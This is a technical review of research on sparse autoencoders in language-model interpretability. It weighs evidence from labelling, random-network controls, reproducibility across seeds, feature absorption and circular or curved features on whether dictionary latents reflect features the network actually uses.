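These figures cover the worst case, where all the interference adds up. In typical cases much of it would cancel, so smaller layers may do well on average. Either way, a language model's layer has room for a discrete code with far more units than neurons, which removes one reason to think the hidden code could not exist. This doesn't show that training produces such a code. Computing with features also requires more width than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe families of logical tasks for which the number of new features that a network of fixed depth can compute grows no faster than roughly the square of its width, rather than exponentially.

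### Rebuilding, uniqueness and use

Discussions of SAEs often conflate the claims that activations can be rebuilt from a few latents, that only one dictionary does this well, and that the network itself uses the parts. The four latents pointing left, right, up and down show that a dictionary can rebuild activations perfectly without having found the features. Shi and colleagues separate such claims with a six-level scale. At the lowest level, a feature only leaves a statistical trace in an activation. At an intermediate level, its direction is recovered, and at the highest, an account in terms of features correctly predicts the results of new experiments.

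An SAE can also reconstruct something that the network does not use, because squared error gives weight to directions along which the activations vary a lot, whether or not that variation affects anything later in the network. Shi and colleagues report a case in which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for the area around a single high-variance direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the network's output and later activations used two. Scrambling that direction everywhere after the first word hardly changed the output.

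Being able to read a feature from an activation does not show that the feature is a real unit either. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that, in a layer with suitable random weights, a dot product can detect whether any two given inputs are present together. The layer was not trained to compute these pairs, and later layers need not use them.

Even if a dictionary were unique, the network might not use the features in it. Garg and colleagues note that the next layer of a network computes a limited number of dot products, one for each of its neurons. A layer with 20,000 neurons therefore cannot extract a million features individually. It might instead respond to mixtures of features that no entry in the dictionary describes. A network could also use a direction that is not unique. For example, an experimenter might change what a model writes about poodles by removing any one of several "poodle"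 directions described above.

The first two claims therefore do not meet the test from the Clouseau example, which is about causes. Suppose one latent stood for the hotel being closed and another for the train being out of service, and both were active when the network produced the conclusion that the butler was lying. The SAE would rebuild the activation equally well whichever of the two the network had relied on.

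## Evidence from what the units respond to

Researchers can examine what activates a latent before asking whether the network relies on it. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web-page requests and Korean text. Ramsey and colleagues aimed their argument at networks whose neurons are hard to interpret in this way. If latents were just as mixed, a dictionary would be a poor candidate for the hidden code, however well it reconstructed the activations.

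### A model with 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied a one-layer transformer whose feed-forward block has 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion of the block's activations, and focused on one with 4,096. They examined four latents in detail, which respond to Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing computer data as letters and digits). They picked these because a simple program can estimate whether a piece of text belongs to each category, without a person having to judge.

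Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent is active. That share rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where it is strongly active. The latent is therefore specific, meaning that when it is active, the script it supposedly stands for is usually present. It is less sensitive, meaning that it is not always active when Arabic script is present. For example, it is inactive on some instances of the prefix "al-", where a second Arabic latent is active instead. No neuron closely resembles either latent, and the neuron closest to the main one responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

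Four hand-picked latents are weak evidence about the other four thousand, so one member of the team scored a sample of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The examples came from the whole range of each unit's activity, not just its peaks. To score highly, a unit needed a confident, specific explanation that fitted both the examples and the words the unit made more likely. The median score was 0 for neurons, meaning the scorer could not form a hypothesis, and 12 for latents. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

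Bricken and colleagues also had Anthropic's model Claude write a label for each latent, then use the label to predict which next words the latent would make more likely in the small model's output. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. The SAE's training uses no information about how its latents affect the output, which makes this result stronger evidence.

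The scoring left out 168 latents that were never active in 100 million examples and 292 that were active on fewer than one in a million. Replacing the block's activations with the SAE's reconstruction lost 21% of what the block contributes to predicting text. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whose replication appears with the paper, also found many readable latents in a similar model, but more than half of that dictionary was almost never active. He also found that a single neuron accounted well for only 4% of the latents' directions, while 92% were spread over more than ten neurons. This matters for the argument of 1990 because it means the readable units are also distributed.

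### How a latent gets its label

Nobody can read through examples for millions of latents, so researchers hand the job to language models. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a procedure that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons. They applied it to dictionaries for Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models:

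1. Run the model on 50,000 fragments of text, each 64 tokens long, and record the latent's activity on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Take the 20 fragments with the strongest activity, show five of them to GPT-4 with the numbers, and ask when the latent is active. The answer is the label.
3. Give GPT-3.5 the label but not the numbers, and ask it to guess the latent's activity on each token of ten fragments, five with strong activity and five chosen at random.
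4. Correlate the guesses with the real numbers. A perfect label scores 1 and a useless one about 0.

The labels for the first few latents in one dictionary had disappointing scores. "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and a label about the letter W scored 0.55. "Actions performed by a subject or object" reads as smoothly as the others but scored −0.11, slightly worse than using no label.

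On average the latents still did much better than the neuron axes, random directions and two older statistical methods, at least in the early layers. By layer 4 the better of the older methods did about as well, and in the last layer the latents had almost no advantage. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the labelling may be partly responsible. Late latents are often easiest to explain by the words they promote, but GPT-4 labelled them using only the text on which they were active. The dictionaries also lost information. Replacing the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with the dictionary's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, from 25 to 40.

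### Thirty-four million latents

Both studies used models far weaker than the ones people talk to. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) instead studied Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the network. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

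Many of these latents respond to something more abstract than a script or a word. One is active on a misspelled variable name in Python, on similar bugs in two other programming languages and on division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Another is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the dictionary's training data contained only text. (Turning this latent up also made the model claim to be the bridge.)

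To measure specificity, Templeton and colleagues had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand active examples for each of four latents chosen for their straightforward meanings. The strongest activations all fitted the label well, and weaker ones fitted less well. Latents again did better than neurons when 100 random latents were compared with 100 random neurons. The researchers did not measure sensitivity systematically, because it is hard to collect an unbiased sample of texts about a given concept.

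*Scaling Monosemanticity* also tested whether its dictionaries lacked latents for things Claude 3 Sonnet knows. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. For each borough, the researchers ran a short prompt that named it, had Sonnet label the five most active latents, and asked a person whether any label picked out the borough. Even in the largest dictionary, they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. About 65% of that dictionary's latents were dead, which left about 12 million live ones.

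The rarer a concept is, the more likely the dictionary is to lack a latent for it. A concept was more likely than not to have a latent once its frequency in the training text reached roughly one divided by the number of live latents. At that rate, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. This pattern fits the theorem of Peng and colleagues, which guarantees the most common features first.

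Activations can contain information that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Sonnet could evidently also name boroughs for which the dictionary had no dedicated latent, so counting labelled latents is a poor way to measure what information a model contains.

### Where labels mislead

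A label is a guess generated by one language model and tested by another on a sample of text, and the choice of sample can determine the result. Many neurons that respond to several unrelated things seem to have a single meaning if you look only at the examples that activate them most strongly, so Bricken and colleagues sampled examples from the whole range of activation strengths.

Random samples, by contrast, can contain too few active examples to test a label. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a latent that responds only to mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles, and so is active on about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of a thousand tokens would contain no active example about nine times out of ten. The label "Socrates" would then get a perfect score, as would any other label for something rare, because the correct prediction is always "inactive".

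Balancing the sample does not remove the problem. Suppose the test has 50 active passages, half about Socrates and half about Los Angeles, and 50 inactive ones. A judge who has only the label "Socrates" gets 25 of the active passages and all 50 inactive ones right. The label scores 75% accuracy even though it misses half of what the latent responds to.

Labels can also be too broad. Cunningham and colleagues describe a latent that is active only on apostrophes, but not on all of them, since other latents respond to those in "we'll" and "don't". The label "apostrophes" would therefore be specific but misleading.

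A low score is also ambiguous. Paulo and Belrose (2026) object in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that the usual procedure does not separate the quality of the one-sentence explanation from the interpretability of the latent. A coherent latent can score badly because GPT-4 described it badly.

### Labels from networks that have learned nothing

If labels reflect what a network has learned, most of them should disappear when the network has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the weights within each matrix of their one-layer model and training a new dictionary on the result. They found many latents for single words, such as "file" and "nature", and others they could not interpret. This seemed to support the view that labels reflect learning.

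This looks less true of larger models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they used the trained version, the version before training, and two versions with new random weights that had the same average and spread as the trained ones. One of those two kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network). As a control, they ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, so a repeated word got a different input each time.

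For each dictionary, a language model labelled 100 random latents, then used only the label to classify whether the marked tokens in a text were those on which the latent was active. The noise control scored near chance. The trained and random versions of the largest model all did well, with overlapping scores. The gap was wider in the smallest models, consistent with what Bricken and colleagues had seen. Measures of how well the SAE reconstructed the activations were also often similar between trained and random versions.

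A short calculation suggests why this can happen. Suppose the embeddings already consist of a few feature directions added together. Multiplying such a sum by any matrix $W$, random or not, gives

$$W(s_1\mathbf{a}_1 + s_2\mathbf{a}_2 + \dots) = s_1 W\mathbf{a}_1 + s_2 W\mathbf{a}_2 + \dots$$

which is again a sum of a few directions, with the same strengths. Real networks also have non-linear steps, but in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found that random networks with such steps kept the sparse structure or even increased it. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers. In either case an SAE could find a direction for the word "nature" in a network that does nothing useful with it.

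Heap and colleagues found one clear difference between the trained and random models, in how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later latents respond to topics rather than words, but stayed low in the random ones. Heap and colleagues conclude that average label scores are not enough to show that a dictionary has found learned features, but they state that they are not claiming SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

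Defenders of SAEs have mostly accepted the result but disputed its implications. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, researchers including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks replied that the result is valid but partly due to the labelling procedure. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that supports the defenders, in which Karvonen and others trained SAEs on networks that process chess games and found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues answer that board games differ from language because useful chess concepts need not be rare. That is a fair point, but it also suggests that the problem is with features that can be read directly from the words, not with SAEs in general.

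### Dictionaries with random parts

Researchers can also keep the trained network and randomise the dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with synthetic data built from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 present at a time. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although their reconstructions captured about two thirds of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the rest 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common features. Having 20 features present at once in 100 dimensions makes this a hard test, but TopK's success with equally common features shows that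 the data contained enough information to recover them.

For real activations, they trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and compared them with three handicapped versions. A frozen decoder has random directions that never change, so only the encoder learns. A frozen encoder fixes at random what each latent looks for, so only its threshold and its decoder direction can adapt. A soft-frozen decoder can move, but each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (The cosine is the dot product of two directions of length one.)

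| Dictionary | Variance captured | Finding a concept with one latent | Editing one fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

These scores are for one type of SAE with about 160 active latents. The third column shows how accurately the single best latent sorts texts by, for example, their language or the profession they describe. Guessing gives 0.5. For the last column, the experimenters copied some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The score is high if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. On a test of labels, the soft-frozen version reached 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

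Korznikov and colleagues overstate slightly when they say that the random versions "match" the trained one. Across several layers, models and types of SAE, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance captured, in 21 of 30 for finding concepts and in 20 of 30 for editing. The soft-frozen decoder can also still learn a lot, because its directions only have to keep a cosine of 0.8 with their starting points. A direction of length one that does so can have a component of 0.6 along any direction at right angles to its starting point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), which is large in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.02. But when Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, the score for finding concepts fell only from 0.66 to 0.64.

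The frozen encoder is the fairest control for labels, because a label describes when a latent is active, and the encoder determines that. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on the label test, where the fully trained dictionary averaged 0.90. So good labels depend on training the encoder. They depend much less on the decoder, whose directions are supposed to be the features, so a dictionary can be readable even if those directions are close to random.

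Korznikov and colleagues defend testing latents one at a time on the grounds that researchers label and manipulate them that way. Such tests could still be unfair if latents work in groups, but even with the best five latents for each concept, the trained dictionaries beat the best random ones by only 3 to 8%. Korznikov and colleagues describe their paper as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

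Flaws in the measures may explain some of these results. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests and the source of several of these scores. Two of its measures failed badly enough that Chanin advises against using them, and the others were noisier and worse at telling SAEs apart than researchers had assumed. If a test barely distinguishes good dictionaries from bad ones, its results are weak evidence whether a dictionary scores high or only ties with a random one.

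### Atomic interpretable units

These disputes are hard to settle partly because nobody has agreed on what a good dictionary would be. Zhang and Wang propose a standard. A dictionary should be a basis of atomic interpretable units, which means that its latents and the concepts people want to explain should correspond one to one. They derive five requirements:

- Each latent stands for one concept.
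- No two latents stand for the same concept.
- Every concept has a latent.
- No latent is dead.
- Only a few latents are active on any input, since nobody can follow an explanation with a thousand terms.

The largest Sonnet dictionary plainly fails the third and fourth, because it has no latents for some boroughs and millions of its latents are dead. For the first two, Zhang and Wang argue that a plain average over latents is misleading, because some latents matter much more than others. They define a latent's dominance on an input as its share of the total activity. In a typical dictionary of many thousands of latents, the ten that are active most often account for 7.8% of the activity.

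They then tested over 28,000 latents from more than 600 SAEs. For each question, a language model was given a latent's label and three passages with low, medium and high activity, and had to rank the passages by activity. Random guessing would succeed one time in six. The model succeeded 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The difference is statistically reliable but small, and two of the seven types of SAE did not show it. It hardly justifies calling the dominant latents polysemantic as a group, but it does count against the hope that they would be the least polysemantic.

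The most dominant quarter of latents appeared 1.64 times as often as its size would predict among pairs with nearly the same decoder direction. Zhang and Wang describe one such pair from a dictionary for Pythia-160M. One latent is active around "the", and the other around possessives such as "whose". In a sample, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. Yet their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.74, and adding either direction to the activations made the word "aim" more likely by a similar amount. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. The two latents would get different labels and so be counted as separate units, even though they add nearly the same thing to the activations.

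The framework measures dictionaries against concepts that people chose, at a level of detail they also chose. A dictionary that met all five requirements would be an excellent vocabulary for explaining a network, but Zhang and Wang accept that meeting them would not be enough to show that the network's later layers use the same vocabulary.

### What a readable label is evidence of

A latent could have the label "kangaroos" and a high score even in a random network, because the word affects the activations in the same way wherever it occurs. But if a latent in a trained network is also active on a passage about large hopping marsupials that never uses the word, random weights would not explain that. The Golden Gate Bridge latent passes this kind of test because it responds to the bridge's names in Russian and Korean, which have no letters in common. The latent for errors in code also passes.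 For latents like these, the label is good evidence that training produced a single pattern for many different-looking inputs.

This evidence undermines one inference in the 1990 argument by Ramsey and colleagues. They were right that individual neurons often can't be interpreted, but it doesn't follow that a network's activity has no interpretable parts.

A label is much weaker evidence about whether the part belongs to the network or to the dictionary, because it describes when the encoder responds and not whether later layers use what it responds to. The lack of a good label is also weak evidence that the part belongs to the dictionary, since a network may use features that nobody can describe yet.

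## Evidence on whether the units have a fixed number and size

If a latent belongs to the network and not just to the dictionary, other dictionaries for the same activations should contain it too. Similarly, two people who decoded the same printout of a word processor's memory by different methods should find the same sentences. Researchers can test this in a neural network by changing the dictionary's size, random starting point or training data and checking whether the latents stay the same.

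In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). The hidden code that worried Ramsey and colleagues would not need to be atomic, since a compound can be a discrete item. But if two very different lists of units described a network equally well, it would be hard to say which items the network stores separately.

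### Larger and smaller dictionaries

Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on the residual stream at layer 8 of the language model GPT-2 Small. They then inserted latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, which they call stitching. If adding a latent reduces the reconstruction error, the smaller dictionary lacked information that the latent captures. If adding it increases the error, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, which is now added twice. The latent can then replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified a latent as new if its cosine similarity with the closest direction in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

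Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the 768-latent dictionary. One of these is for the phrase "make sure", and the closest direction in the smaller dictionary has a cosine of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this latent was active than on other inputs, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher. This shows that small dictionaries are incomplete, but the units they do include could still be correct.

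The latents that did have counterparts are more of a problem for the idea of canonical units. Some resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, as if the larger dictionary had combined them. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each direction. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. It split the latent for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary about the same size as the meta-SAE.

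The meta-SAE captured only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may well combine something specific to Einstein with parts it shares with other latents. This mixture is to be expected if the network adds its "scientist" and "German" features whenever a text mentions him. The latent would then be a bad candidate for a separately stored item, because subtracting it from an activation would also remove some of "scientist" and "German".

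### Why training can favour compounds

Leask and colleagues illustrate the cause with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Suppose that "red" has the direction $\mathbf{r}$ and "circle" the direction $\mathbf{c}$, both of length one and at right angles, and that a picture of a red circle produces the activation $\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{c}$. A dictionary with a latent for each needs both at strength 1, which costs 2 in L1 penalty (before multiplying by $\lambda$). A dictionary could instead have one "red circle" latent. Its direction must also have length one, and since $\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{c}$ has length $\sqrt2$,

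$$\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{c} = \sqrt2 \times \frac{\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{c}}{\sqrt2}$$

so the compound latent is active at strength $\sqrt2$, at a cost of about 1.41. Both dictionaries rebuild the activation exactly, and the penalty favours the compound.

Describing every coloured shape with compound latents takes nine latents, where six simple ones would do. A dictionary limited to six latents has to use the simple ones, but one with nine can do better on the training objective by using compounds. Making a dictionary larger can therefore improve completeness but reduce atomicity. Other ways of enforcing sparsity do not necessarily avoid this. A TopK dictionary limited to one latent per input has to learn compounds, and one allowed two can reconstruct every picture perfectly with either simple or compound latents.

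The calculation assumes that colour and shape are always present at the same strength. If an activation contained half as much red as circle, the compound latent alone could not rebuild it exactly. This is why the uniqueness theorem described earlier requires features to combine at varied strengths. A dictionary would also need a separate latent for red if red sometimes occurred without any shape. So how strongly a dictionary tends towards compounds in a real network depends on how the network's features vary, which nobody knows in advance.

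The network is the same whichever dictionary one uses to describe it. With six latents, one can remove "red" by switching off a single latent. With nine, no latent stands for red alone, and three latents each contain a share of it. A researcher who had only the nine-latent dictionary might wrongly conclude that the network does not store red separately. They would also be wrong to infer from nine separately removable latents that the network has a separate record for each coloured shape.

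### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when several specific latents in a larger dictionary replace a general latent in a smaller one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with two latents for words that begin with L, one for the capital letter and one for the lower-case letter. Splits like this do little harm, because both latents are easy to find and whether one or two is better depends on how much detail one wants.

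They also found what they call absorption, the problem described earlier with dogs and poodles, in which a general latent doesn't activate on some examples because a more specific latent already includes its direction. The L1 penalty encourages this, as in the "red circle" example. For the word "short", the penalty is 2 with one latent for the word and another for "starts with S", and 1.41 with a single "short" latent that includes the S part.

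Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption artificially. They trained an SAE with four latents on sums of four features whose directions were at right angles. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then changed the data so that the second feature occurred only when the first did. The latent for the first feature then did not activate when the second was present, and the latent for the second contained both directions. The features were sparse and linear, and the dictionary had the right number of latents, so the hierarchy alone was enough to cause absorption.

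Chanin and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B to give the first letter of a word. As a baseline, they used labelled examples to train a linear probe for each letter, a direction that separates words beginning with that letter from the rest. None of the dictionaries had letter latents that classified words as well as the probes did. In one dictionary with about 16,000 latents, the main latent for S did not activate on "short", although the model could spell the word. A latent for the word "short" itself activated instead. Its cosine similarity with the probe was only about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the "starts with S" direction. Switching off the "short" latent harmed the model's answer far more than switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, switching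 it off made little difference.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds for Gemma 2 2B and fewer for two other models. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably understates how common absorption is, because it counts only cases where the main latent does not activate at all and one other latent clearly dominates.

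Deleting the S latent to erase "starts with S" would leave the model able to spell "short". However, the same probe direction worked for "short" and for other words, and removing it from the "short" latent removed that latent's effect on spelling. The network therefore seems to have had a common direction that the dictionary divided between latents, rather than storing the information separately for "short". Absorption is better evidence about SAEs than about networks, but it does mean that an inactive latent is poor evidence that the network is not representing something.

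### Different seeds, different latents

An SAE's training starts from random directions determined by a number called the seed. If the activations determined the units, two runs that differed only in their seeds would end with the same latents in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on a feed-forward block of Pythia-160M in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then paired the two sets of latents to maximize the average cosine, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

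Dictionaries trained from different random seeds shared only 42% of their latents. For the larger model Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of 131,072 latents shared 30%. With nine seeds for Pythia-160M, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some unmatched latents were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1, but the latent paired with it in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the features "truly used" by the model.

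They also found that how much the features overlap between SAEs depends on the training setup. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced it. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped with one another more than TopK SAEs did.

A latent without a counterpart could be an accident of training, or it could be one of several ways to describe something real. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried to distinguish these cases with 96 TopK dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For every latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, 75% of the other dictionaries did. This is higher than the figures from Paulo and Belrose, but the model was different, the dictionaries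 were smaller, and the encoder directions did not have to match. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Gerasimov and colleagues call these groups stable and unstable. Even after ten times as much training, about 8% of the latents were unstable.

Stable latents matter more to the network's output. Unstable latents are active less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's prediction of the next token. Labels of unstable latents mentioned substrings more often (39%, against 11% for stable latents) and phrases less often (4%, against 32%).

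They also repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights. Labels could still score well, as Heap and colleagues had found for other models, but the stable latents largely disappeared. Unlike label scores, reproducibility therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one. This result is from one small model, but it is some of the better evidence that a large part of a dictionary reflects something the network has learned.

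The unstable latents from one run occupied much the same region of the activation space as those from another. A synthetic example shows how this can happen. Of 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a latent for one of the 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. Many different sets of directions can describe the points of a plane, and each run produced a different set.

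This may also happen in GPT-2, but the evidence there is weaker. The unstable latents filled a region whose effective dimension was 59 to 65% of the full space, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. This layer of GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, so the region still has an effective dimension of more than 450. It could consist of many small planes, but the measurement does not show this, and Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained every unstable latent.

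The latents a dictionary learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the reconstructions were already close to the reference's, but in one type of dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the latents matched under a strict test like Paulo and Belrose's. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. A dictionary's latents can therefore keep changing after its reconstructions have nearly stopped improving. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that dictionaries converge on the same latents as training data increases, but the proof assumes the disputed claim that all the best dictionaries contain the same features.

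All these experiments compare dictionaries for a single network, whereas testing for a shared kind requires comparing different networks. If two dictionaries for the same network share 30% of their latents, a low overlap between the dictionaries of two networks is a poor measure of how different the networks are. It would be fairer to compare the regions that the latents fill. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Lan and others that found similar regions even across different language models. That would count against the claim that networks with the same knowledge have nothing in common, although having similar regions is much less than sharing a belief.

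### Circles and curves

So far, this report has assumed that each feature is a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, argue that some features need several dimensions. A feature that fills a plane might be two simpler features. They therefore count a feature as multidimensional only if it cannot be split into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, as breeds of dog might.

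To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar decoder directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the shape of the result. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each lay on a circle in calendar order. They also report, based on interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, that these models use the circles to do arithmetic with days and months.

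A short calculation shows what a sparse dictionary does with a circle. Suppose a feature can take any position on a circle of radius one. If a latent points exactly at the current position, the L1 cost is 1. If the position is halfway between two latents that are an angle $\varphi$ apart, rebuilding it exactly takes both of them, at a total cost of

$$\frac{1}{\cos(\varphi/2)}$$

The penalty in this worst case is 1.41 with four evenly spaced latents, 1.11 with seven, and 1.01 with twenty. Extra latents keep lowering the penalty by smaller and smaller amounts, so the number assigned to the circle depends on how many the dictionary can spare. If the positions are evenly spread, rotating the whole set of latents by a few degrees makes no difference on average, so different seeds can produce different sets. The circle would then be real without containing a definite number of units.

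Days of the week could be an exception. If the network uses only seven points on the circle, seven latents aimed at those points each incur a penalty of exactly 1, and an eighth brings no improvement. Engels and colleagues thought the network also used points in between, since phrases such as "early morning" moved the representation of a day slightly towards the day before. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) looked for these intermediate points in *Spokes, not a Ring* and found very little evidence of them.

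Researchers drew a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B, then pushed the model's activations along it at an early layer. The later layers changed little near each day and quickly in between. A similar push close to the output produced a smooth change, which may explain why earlier work had found a continuous ring. Clock times moved a day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees round the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing a day halfway to its neighbour changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size along a separate direction for time of day changed it by one to two hours. When a prompt left it unclear whether the day was Monday or Tuesday, the activation moved inwards from one of the two days rather than to a point between them.

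So at least one apparent continuum seems to be a set of seven discrete states. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are already a discrete concept and that colours, for example, might behave differently. They also found that part of the step-like pattern came from the output scores for the day names.

Character counts are a better example of a real quantity. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters the line already contains, although its input is only tokens. In a dictionary of 10 million latents, they found ten that tracked this count, each active over a range. One covered roughly 35 to 55 characters and the next 45 to 65. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions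 captured 95% of their variation. Replacing the part of an activation in those six dimensions with the average for another count changed whether the model started a new line.

The curve and the ten latents describe the same thing. Two or three latents are active at most counts, and their relative strengths give the position on the curve quite accurately. Gurnee and colleagues found the ten latents in dictionaries of different sizes, though some split according to line width. The latents are therefore fairly reproducible, but they are not separate items in the way Henry's keys are. No latent represents "42 characters" alone, and one could not remove that count without also changing 41 and 43. Gurnee and colleagues say that breaking the curve into many small pieces imposes a "complexity tax" on the explanation, though they needed the pieces to find the curve.

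Mathematicians call smooth curves and surfaces of this kind manifolds. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (April 2026) tested how well SAEs capture them in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* Ideally, a small fixed group of latents would be active everywhere on a manifold and would together span the dimensions it fills. Alternatively, each latent could cover its own patch. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B and counted how many latents it took to rebuild the manifolds for concepts such as temperature, colour and years. On average across the five types, it took many more latents than the number of dimensions the manifold fills. The latents mostly covered overlapping patches, with a good deal of redundancy. On the manifold for years, some latents followed the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, and others followed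 the decade.

If Bhalla and colleagues are right, many disagreements between seeds are just different ways of dividing up the same space. It is also hard to tell which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions, but this failed to separate days, colours and temperature. Grouping latents by whether they tend to be active together or exclude one another worked much better, though Bhalla and colleagues regard this as a workaround.

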